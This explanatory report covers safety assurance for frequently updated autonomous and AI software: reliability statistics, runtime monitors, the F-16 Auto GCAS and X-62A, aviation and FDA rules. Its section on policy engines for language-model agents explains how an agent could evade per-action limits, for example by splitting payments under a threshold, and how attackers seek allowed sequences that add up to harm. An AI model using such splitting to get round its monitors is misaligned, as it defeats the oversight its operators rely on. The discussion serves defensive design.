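After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who claims a higher chance must have had good reasons for confidence before the test.

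Redundancy could get round this problem if programs failed independently. Testers could show that each of two programs fails less than once in 10,000 trials, then multiply the two figures to claim that both fail together less than once in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some inputs are difficult for all programmers to handle.

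Faster computers help more, especially with systems that rarely have to act. Draft UK nuclear guidelines from 1991 advised against assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that figure for an emergency shutdown system would require 30,000 simulated emergencies, which would take three weeks at one a minute. But a flight control system may process ten inputs every second, so its billion hours contain 36 trillion inputs.

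Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap simulation has made much longer tests possible. They say the main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test oracle can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

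### How many miles a driverless car needs

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

Driving those 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are better takes much more driving. The table gives the distance needed if the cars really are 20% safer, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

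| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match people | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A larger improvement is easier to detect. If the cars' injury and death rates were half those of human drivers, about 26 million miles would be enough to show the difference for injuries and about 1.8 billion for deaths. A driverless taxi company could therefore have good evidence about injuries many years before it had comparable evidence about deaths.

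A small fleet drives too few miles to establish much about injury rates, as Google's early road record shows. Its cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of which involved an injury. That is about 154 injury crashes per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 19 to 556. The human figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles is well within that interval, although the two counts aren't quite the same because one crash can injure several people. Researchers at Virginia Tech compared Google's fleet with human drivers and found that it might have fewer crashes involving only property damage, but they couldn't draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

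This record also comes from cars with trained operators, who were usually ready to take over, and it pools six years of development, so it can't show how safe the final version would have been without an operator.

Later fleets have driven much further with nobody at the wheel, but their crash figures need the same checks. The human comparison should cover similar roads, vehicles and weather. It should also be recent, because the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Unless the company reports miles and crashes for each software version, a narrow confidence interval for the whole fleet may be weak evidence of how safe the newest version is.

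### What an update does to the evidence

In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accordingly requires test evidence to come from the version of the software that the claim is about.

Consider a fleet that runs for a total of 1,000 hours a day and never fails:

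| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours | Time for this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 days |
| Less than one in 1 million hours | 3 million | 8 years |
| Less than one in 10 million hours | 30 million | 82 years |
| Less than one in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

If the developer updates the software every month, gathering evidence for even the weakest claim in the table takes the whole month, and the next version replaces the tested one on the day the evidence is complete. To gather enough evidence in one month to support a claim of one failure in 10 million hours, the developer would need about 42,000 vehicles running around the clock.

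After ten years of monthly updates, this fleet would have driven 3.65 million hours without a failure. If all the versions count as one system, that record supports a rate below one failure in 1.2 million hours. The current version alone has at most a month of evidence, which supports only a rate below one in 10,000 hours. The two bounds differ by a factor of 120, and which one applies depends on what the updates changed.

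Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its past successes, and it can also be used to judge how far a record of trouble-free updates supports the next one. If all n independent attempts so far have succeeded, and there is no prior opinion, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty good updates, the chance that the next one is bad is therefore 1 in 22, which is far too high for a car's brakes, though it may be acceptable for a shopping app.

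Reliability growth models treat successive software versions as a series and project the trend in failures forward. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted such models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars, during which Waymo kept updating the software. The trend is useful for planning, but failures can rise after a single update even when the trend is downward. *Safety Case Templates* therefore still calls for some road testing of each version.

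Reliability also improves more slowly as the common faults are removed. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Some large systems reached a point where a fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### Carrying evidence to the next version

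Developers usually know something about a new version before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without overstating it. Assessors state only some of their beliefs, and the method makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them.

Suppose they have confidence θ, before testing, that the new version's failure rate is no higher than some very low rate e. They want to show that it is below p, which is less strict. After n trials without a failure, their confidence is at least:

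θ(1 − e)ⁿ / [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the worst case because it assumes the two versions that are hardest to tell apart by testing: a good one that is only just good enough, with a rate of exactly e, and a bad one that is barely worse than p.

If p is one failure in 10,000 hours and e is one in a million, assessors who start with 90% confidence need about 7,500 failure-free hours to reach 95%, which the fleet can complete in about a week. Starting from 80% confidence, they need 15,700 hours, and from 50% they need 29,700, almost as many as the ordinary rule requires. The method therefore saves much time only if the assessors are already confident, and somebody has to justify that confidence.

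One source of confidence in a new version is the old version's record, combined with an argument that the new version is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses a "no-worse-than" assumption for a self-driving car that moves from autumn and winter conditions to spring and summer, which is plausible because the roads are usually less slippery. For an update, the argument is easiest to make if the change is small and isolated from the rest of the system. It is much harder for a retrained network, where any answer may have changed.

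Importance sampling gets more evidence from each hour of simulation. Testers make rare, dangerous events happen often, then reduce the weight of each failure to correct for this. Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 10,000, and the testers include a child on half of their simulated trips. Each failure with a child then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the car fails on 5 of 1,000 simulated trips, all of them with a child, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one failure in a million trips. With ordinary testing, testers would need about a million trips to see one such failure.

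Testers can run a new version through the same simulations overnight, but the result is reliable only if the simulator is accurate and the testers know how often children run into the road. The simulations also leave out any danger that nobody thought to include.

Developers can also replay recorded cases through the new version. This works well for a component that only labels images, because its answer doesn't change the picture. It works less well for a car, because once the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Somebody has to model what the other drivers would have done, and the evidence depends on that model. Replay also assumes that future trips will resemble the recorded ones and that the developers didn't train the new version on the same recordings.

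In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a problem in assessing a safety monitor that can stop a car. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor hadn't braked, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that this reconstruction may not be definitive.

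They also warn about records that lack detail. In their invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Developers who hope to reuse evidence should therefore decide what to record, including which version made each decision, before the first version goes into service.

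### When the conditions of use change

Distribution shift, a change in the conditions a system operates in, can make test evidence out of date even if nobody changes the software. Suppose a car fails once in 100,000 hours on dry roads and once in 1,000 hours in snow. If snow makes up 1% of the test hours, the overall rate is about one failure in 50,000 hours. In a winter when snow makes up 30% of the driving hours, the same car fails about once in 3,300 hours. More testing in the original mix of weather would not have revealed the winter failure rate.

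If testers report a separate failure rate for each condition, an assessor can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix of conditions. This doesn't help with conditions that are missing from the tests, and each condition needs its own 3/p trials. Splitting 30,000 hours equally among ten kinds of weather leaves 3,000 hours for each, which can support a claim no stronger than one failure per 1,000 hours.

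Conformal prediction is a statistical method with a similar weakness. It makes a model give a set of possible answers in place of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. For an image classifier, it could work like this:

1. Engineers collect 999 labelled images that they didn't use in training.
2. For each image, they calculate an error score, which is higher when the model gives the correct label a lower probability.
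3. They sort the scores and take the 950th lowest as a limit.
4. For each new image, the system reports every label whose score is no higher than that limit.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. That score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being within the limit, however poor the model is. A poor model gives longer lists, which may be too vague to use.

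This suits frequent updates, because engineers can run a new model on fresh labelled images and set a new limit the same day. But the 95% is an average over all images. If the list contains the right answer for 99% of daytime images and 75% of night images, and one image in six is taken at night, the average is 95%. If half the images are taken at night, the average falls to 87%, even with the same model and limit.

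### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for neural networks based on sampling. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances, ε, such as glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. Their argument for involving the regulator is that the acceptable risk is a public decision and shouldn't be left to the developer. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to check the network:

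1. Draw images at random from one category, such as pedestrians, and keep those the network labels correctly.
2. Make many altered copies of each image within the range ε.
3. Run the network on the copies and record the highest score it gives to any wrong label.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and transform them mathematically if they don't.
5. Use the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong label's score would cross a chosen threshold.
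6. Average the results over all the images and add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average may lie from the true one.

If the resulting upper limit is no higher than δ, the network gets its certificate. The developer needs the network's scores but not its weights, and can repeat the procedure automatically after each update.

The method is accurate for common failures. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. In a test on language models with random typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, even though the scores didn't follow a bell curve.

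Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic braking system for cars, has a far stricter limit of one failure in a billion hours. They describe how certification would proceed but report no measurements. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand samples are enough to check that the curve fits near the average, but not that it fits this far out, where the dangerous cases are.

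The safety margin makes the target even harder to reach. Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but don't give the result. The formula, ln(100)/(2δ²), gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. A test that simply counts failures would need 4.6 billion trials, provided it found none. For a limit of one in 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 million images, which is practical for many networks.

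Another limitation is that the procedure starts from images the network already labels correctly. A network that missed one pedestrian in 20 in perfect weather could still score well, because the calculation would exclude the images it got wrong. The certificate therefore covers only how well correct answers withstand disturbances, and a developer would need separate evidence about the overall error rate.

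Levy and Perl accept that the certificate becomes invalid if real conditions go outside the range ε. They suggest fitting the car with a monitor that detects this and stops the car safely.

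## Runtime monitors that guard an unverified component

Levy and Perl would add a monitor to a car whose neural network already has a certificate. Runtime assurance goes further and relies on the monitor for safety. A simple, verified monitor watches an unverified component and overrides it when safety is threatened. Certifiers can then concentrate on the monitor, which can stay the same while the component changes every few weeks.

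### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture. It has an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, and a backup controller, which is simple enough to verify and only has to keep the system safe. Many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts what state the system would be in after carrying out that command.
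3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command on. If not, the switch gives control to the backup.
5. Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the untrusted controller.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the system is still in a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as one from which the backup can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. Checking that the system is safe now isn't enough. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no backup can save.

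The proof works like a loop invariant proof. The system starts in a recoverable state. The monitor accepts a command from the untrusted controller only if the next state is also recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over and keeps the system in a recoverable state. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable states, whatever commands the untrusted controller issues.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

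Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, and it takes half a second from the monitor's last measurement until the brakes work. At speed v, with delay t and braking rate b, the car needs this much room:

distance = vt + v² / 2b = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

This assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. An untrusted controller might accelerate instead, so the monitor has to allow for the worst it could do. If the engine can add speed at a rate a of 3 m/s every second, the formula becomes:

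distance = vt + at² / 2 + (v + at)² / 2b

The car could reach 21.5 m/s before the brakes take effect, so the monitor must switch to braking at least 56.6 metres from the wall. The table gives the switching distance for other speeds and for a wet road, where braking is half as strong.

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 18.6 m | 31.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 56.6 m | 102.8 m |
| 30 m/s | 114.6 m | 213.8 m |

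If the monitor is set for a dry road but the road is wet, it will switch at 56.6 metres and the car could still hit the wall at about 15 m/s. The designer could always assume a wet road, but then the monitor would often brake unnecessarily.

For a car and a wall, engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance. For a more complex system, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends safely. Hobbs and colleagues note that this needs more onboard computing power, and that predictions become less accurate further into the future.

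### What an update leaves untouched

The wall calculation depends on the car's brakes, engine and delay, but not on how the controller chooses its commands. A developer can therefore retrain the network without redoing the proof, but new tyres, a heavier load or a slower sensor would require a new calculation.

An update can also affect the monitor indirectly. If a larger network runs on the same computer as the monitor and slows the monitor down, the half-second delay may no longer be enough. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee fails if an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the backup. Both therefore need protection from the software they guard, and a formally verified kernel such as seL4 can help provide it.

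An update can increase the risk even when the proof still holds, by making the monitor intervene more often. Suppose the backup fails once in every 1,000 times it takes over, perhaps because a sensor is broken. If it has to take over from the network once in 10,000 hours, the whole system fails about once in 10 million hours. If it has to take over from a new version every hour, the system fails about once in 1,000 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that a monitor doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. A sensible release test would run each new version in simulation and count the interventions.

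Developers may be able to change the backup as well. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. In designs like this, the backup proposes a complete plan for reaching safety, and the monitor verifies it before letting the untrusted controller continue. If the backup can't find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s. Developers then have to trust the monitor and its model of how the aircraft moves.

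### The ASTM standard

ASTM International first published F3269, its standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Under the standard, the untrusted component may be any "complex function" that hasn't been through accepted aviation processes such as DO-178C, including machine learning and off-the-shelf products whose source code is unavailable.

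The monitor, the switch, the backup and an "input manager" that checks incoming data must all meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. If a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, meeting that level will be very demanding. The designer must also account for every delay from sensor input to completed recovery, and define two limits. The outer limit is one the aircraft must never cross, like the wall, and the inner limit triggers the backup, like the 56.6-metre line.

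The standard also requires designers to calculate the conditions in which the protection works. It works only when a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can deal with it. If the monitor works in fog but the backup needs a clear view, the aircraft has no protection in fog, and the designer must ensure that nobody relies on the system in those conditions.

ASTM says that the 2021 edition allows upgrades to the complex function after certification, to "minimize subsequent modifications" to the approval. This supports frequent updates, though "minimize" leaves room for a regulator to require some changes to the approval. According to the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions when the committee wrote it. A developer who follows the standard therefore has a good argument for approval, but a regulator still has to accept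 it.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, is the strongest evidence that this design works outside the laboratory. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may pass out, become disoriented or fixate on a target.

Auto GCAS uses navigation data and a digital terrain map to predict the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery now. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

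Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, from before 2020, credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and says more than 600 of the jets carried it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% is the developers' estimate, while the saves are real events.

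Earlier attempts show how much false alarms matter. Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six manual warning systems, but its accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed, according to an engineer quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The systems couldn't help an unconscious pilot, and they often annoyed conscious pilots by warning too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

The Auto GCAS team therefore ranked its requirements unusually, putting "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The team concluded that the system wouldn't be a nuisance if it stepped in only when waiting another 1.5 seconds would make it too late to avoid the ground. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

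This record applies less directly to learned controllers. A trained pilot rarely comes close to hitting the ground, so Auto GCAS seldom has to act. A neural network that has learned to fly as low as possible might approach the limit on every flight, so the monitor would have to intervene far more often.

### AI pilots in the X-62A and the F-16

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test AI pilots. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight, a remarkable pace for software that flies a fighter, though Kohler doesn't say how many of the lines belonged to the AI pilots, and the total may count some lines more than once.

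The X-62A's test software runs alongside the original flight control computer, according to *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* from Calspan, a company that worked on the aircraft. The aircraft can disconnect the test system if it detects unsafe commands, and so can a safety pilot, who is always on board. During 12 AI flights in December 2022, engineers switched between AI pilots in minutes. An official quoted by AFRL credits the safety trip system with letting the team update an AI pilot and fly it again within hours.

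In the dogfights of 2023, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. A person could easily take that long to notice a problem and react, so a safety pilot is a weak backup at such moments unless the rules require the aircraft to turn away earlier.

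In July 2026 an AI agent began flying F-16s from the VENOM programme. DARPA (2026) says engineers added the AI controls without changing the jet's core software, and that a pilot can switch between human and AI control. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that the modified aircraft first went through months of ground tests, then flights in June to check the new equipment.

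These are test flights with safety pilots on board, so they show that a team can change an AI pilot quickly during testing, but not that anyone has certified one for service. DARPA plans to move on to several aircraft at once and expects the work to help people command teams of uncrewed jets. On those jets, an automatic monitor and backup would have to do the safety pilot's job.

### A taxiing aircraft with a faulty network

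DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried the idea on a neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a similar taxiing study, sets the largest acceptable distance from the line at 2 metres.

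*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace design based on the 2017 edition of F3269. The team used monitors because it couldn't rely on traceability, code coverage or formal proof to rule out unintended behaviour. The design had several kinds of monitor, and a tool generated some of the critical components from formal specifications. When the team simulated a defect in the network, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

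A simulated defect is a good test of the switch, but the engineers knew which defect they had inserted. A real defect might affect something that none of the monitors measures.

### Where the protection fails

The taxiing system would have a serious weakness if a monitor used the network's estimate of position. If the network reported that the aircraft was half a metre from the line when it was really 3 metres away, the monitor would detect no problem. The monitor's proof would still be valid, because it assumes a correct position.

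The input manager in F3269 partly addresses this by comparing independent measurements with each other and with known rules of motion. It would reject a position that jumped sideways by 3 metres in a tenth of a second, but it might miss an error that grew slowly, unless a separate source, such as satellite navigation, disagreed. A car's monitor could use radar to detect any solid object ahead without having to recognise a pedestrian, but it might then brake for harmless rubbish.

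Such false alarms add up quickly. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the car will brake for no reason about every 28 hours of driving, which could cause a crash on a busy motorway. Designers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers.

Some systems have no simple safe fallback. A car can usually stop safely, though not on a railway crossing. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup might circle over a safe area, which works only until the fuel runs out. Two dangers can also require opposite responses, such as when another aircraft approaches from above and the ground is close below. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the most critical danger first, even if that breaks a less important limit. Designers can combine the responses into one system, but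 this costs more and takes longer.

A monitor can enforce only limits expressed in quantities it can measure, such as distance, speed and height. It can't enforce a ban on advice that would harm a patient or on attacking a school, because recognizing those cases is the difficult job that people wanted the AI to do.

### Policy engines for software agents

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails, changing files or making payments. Developers can put a policy engine between the model and the tools to check each requested action against written rules. The engine is the monitor, and its usual fallback is to refuse the request or ask a person. The engine can be small enough for a formal proof that it applies the rules as written. A vendor could then replace the model every two months without redoing the proof.

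A runtime monitor works best when the harm depends on facts it can read. For an agent that pays invoices, the rules might allow payments only to approved suppliers and require a person's consent for payments above $1,000. The monitor can check the recipient and the amount regardless of how the model reached its decision.

Checking one action at a time isn't enough, because individually harmless actions can add up to a large loss. An agent could make 50 payments of $990 and spend $49,500 without breaking the $1,000 rule. If the engine also enforces a total of $5,000 a day, the agent can lose no more than that in a day. This daily limit is the nearest equivalent to the braking distance, because it has to take effect while the organisation can still afford the worst the agent might do.

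No equation predicts the result of every software action the way one does for braking, so designers have to rely on actions that people can undo. An engine could let an agent move files to an archive but require a person to approve permanent deletion. Refusing an action isn't always safe. Stopping an agent partway through moving a database may leave the system in a worse state than before, so designers need a tested way to reverse the steps already completed.

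The engine must also see every action in enough detail. If an agent can run any program it writes, a request to "run this script" reveals little about what the script will do. The agent then needs an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the script can reach. A second language model could judge the script and might catch some problems, but it would be another unverified component.

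An evaluation of a policy engine should report both how many harmful actions got through and how many legitimate tasks the agent could still finish, because an engine that refuses everything would let no harmful actions through. The evaluation should also include attackers who know the rules, since they will look for harmful sequences in which every step is allowed. Even a very good result would not cover harm done through words alone. For example, if an agent may send a doctor a summary of a patient's records, the engine can confirm that the doctor is allowed to receive it, but not that the summary gives the right dose.

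## Rules for learned components and changes approved in advance

Because a monitor can't catch every kind of error, regulators also need evidence about the learned component itself. Aviation authorities are still writing rules for this evidence. The US medical regulator already approves some future changes along with the product.

### The W-shaped process

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". Ordinary aircraft development follows a V, with requirements and design down one side and the matching tests up the other. In 2020, Daedalean and EASA adapted the V into a W for machine learning. Engineers train and check a model in the first half of the W, then turn it into aircraft software and check it again in the second.

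EASA set out the steps in a concept paper in March 2024:

| Step | Evidence | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A reviewed list of what the component must do, under which conditions, and what data it needs | Little, because experts must judge whether the list is complete |
| Data management | Labelled data, with a record of its origin and every alteration | Clean and track the data, and help with labels |
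| Learning process management | The chosen type of model, training method and target figures | Record the settings |
| Training | Learning curves and results on a validation set | Almost everything |
| Verification of the trained model | Results on a separate test set, including disturbed images and bad weather | Run the tests |
| Implementation | A description of the model and of each conversion step | Convert the model |
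| Verification on the aircraft's computer | The same tests, repeated there | Run the tests and compare results |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirmation that the earlier checks covered every requirement and condition | Count what the tests covered |

The conditions in the first row are the operational design domain. For a network that finds runways in camera images, they would include the weather, the time of day, and camera properties such as blur.

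Data completeness is hard to check automatically. One method divides each condition into ranges, such as ten bands of brightness, and counts the images in every combination. Eight conditions with ten ranges each give 100 million combinations, too many to fill with images. EASA also asks for results that cover every pair of conditions. Checking pairs requires only 2,800 combinations of ranges, but it could miss an error that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens are all present. According to EASA, a research project on these methods found that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

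EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model will do in operation than in development. One classical formula is:

gap < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex a pattern this type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If d is a million and the developers have 100 million training images, the bound is still about 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

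A bound based only on the test set doesn't depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to bound the gap between the measured and true error rates at one percentage point with 95% confidence, provided the developers haven't used those images to choose the model.

That condition makes frequent retraining laborious. EASA warns that developers may need a new test set if a model fails its test and they go back to change the data or settings. A team that needed 15,000 new images for an update every two months would have to label 90,000 a year. A computer can repeat most of the W-shaped process overnight, but it can't supply new, correctly labelled pictures of real runways.

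Before reusing a trained model, a team must assess whether the model's purpose, operating conditions and performance suit the new job. If the model came from another company, the team must also identify any functions it doesn't need and prepare to switch them off. A team can do this for a classifier with a few unwanted labels, but nobody could list all the unused functions of a large language model.

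### What the aviation rules leave out

EASA's concept paper is guidance. It excludes online learning, in which a model keeps changing during use, and EASA won't accept such applications for now. The paper also limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, to components at low assurance levels.

EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which relies on written rules and logic. It also covers automation with no human user present.

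Formal rules are taking longer. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says that a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. In a status paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal and the draft guidance, but no finished rule.

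The joint American and European standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is narrower. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and then freeze it. The draft applies only up to Level C, so developers can't use it where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The standard won't cover reinforcement learning until its second edition.

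The standards bodies aimed to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The date may have slipped, because Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming that August.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, because the two need different methods of assurance. The roadmap is a plan for developing rules and doesn't itself approve anything. The FAA also joined the group that helped EASA with its 2025 proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, so the two agencies' rules may end up similar.

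Excluding online learning is sensible, since test results describe a fixed model. But a vendor can freeze its model and still replace it every two months. Learning assurance lists the evidence the vendor has to produce for each replacement, which should make approval more predictable, though not necessarily faster.

### Checking that the aircraft runs the model the engineers tested

Engineers usually train a network on different hardware from the aircraft's, so rounding can slightly change the model's answers once it is converted to run on the aircraft. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose a way to carry the trained model's test results over to the converted one.

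Suppose a network estimates height above the runway, and its error must never exceed 10 metres. On the test images, the trained model's largest error is 9.2 metres. If the converted model's answers on those images never differ from the trained model's by more than 0.8 metres, its error can't exceed 10 metres, because:

largest error after conversion ≤ largest error before + largest difference between the two models

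Valot and colleagues give similar formulas for other measures of error. Their formula for mean squared error looks wrong as printed. It allows for an increase of ε² + 2ε|bias|, where ε is the largest difference between the models and bias is the trained model's average error.

Suppose a model's errors on two images are +10 and −10 metres, so its bias is zero. If conversion moves both answers one metre further from the truth, the mean squared error rises by 21, from 100 to 121, but the formula allows for a rise of only 1. Replacing the bias with the average size of the errors, 10 metres, gives the correct figure. An engineer who relied on the printed formula could approve a converted model that exceeds its error limit.

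Developers can reduce the difference by specifying the calculation in more detail. Valot and colleagues describe four levels:

1. the mathematical formulas;
2. the format in which the computer stores each number;
3. the order of every addition and multiplication;
4. the way the hardware carries out each operation, so that the two models agree to the last digit.

The fourth level is very expensive, and the training software changes regularly. Valot and colleagues report that their converted models could keep the required properties even when they used less precise numbers or ran on embedded hardware.

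This method suits frequent updates because a computer can repeat the comparison for each new version. But it measures the differences only on chosen inputs, so the models could differ more on other inputs. EASA expects that developers will need specific verification methods for this step, such as formal methods.

### How a predetermined change plan works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads X-rays. A company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For 510(k) clearance, the most common route, the FDA aims to decide in 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

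Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change plan along with a device. (The FDA calls it a predetermined change control plan.) The company can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its limits.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and release the update.
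- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, a company might make software that flags adult chest X-rays for a possible collapsed lung. The company has a sealed test set of 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 2,000 without. The cleared version finds 460 of the 500 and raises a false alarm on 200 of the 2,000. The plan lets the company retrain the network on new X-rays from two listed models of X-ray machine. It may release a new version that finds at least 460 cases with no more than 200 false alarms.

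| Proposed update | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Retrain on 20,000 more X-rays from the listed machines, with 465 cases found and 190 false alarms | The company may release it |
| The same retraining, with 455 cases found | The version fails, and the old one stays in use |
| Accept images from a portable X-ray machine | Outside the plan, which lists two other machines |
| Read children's X-rays | Outside the plan, because the clearance covers adults |
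| Let the software replace the radiologist | Outside the plan, because this is a new intended use |

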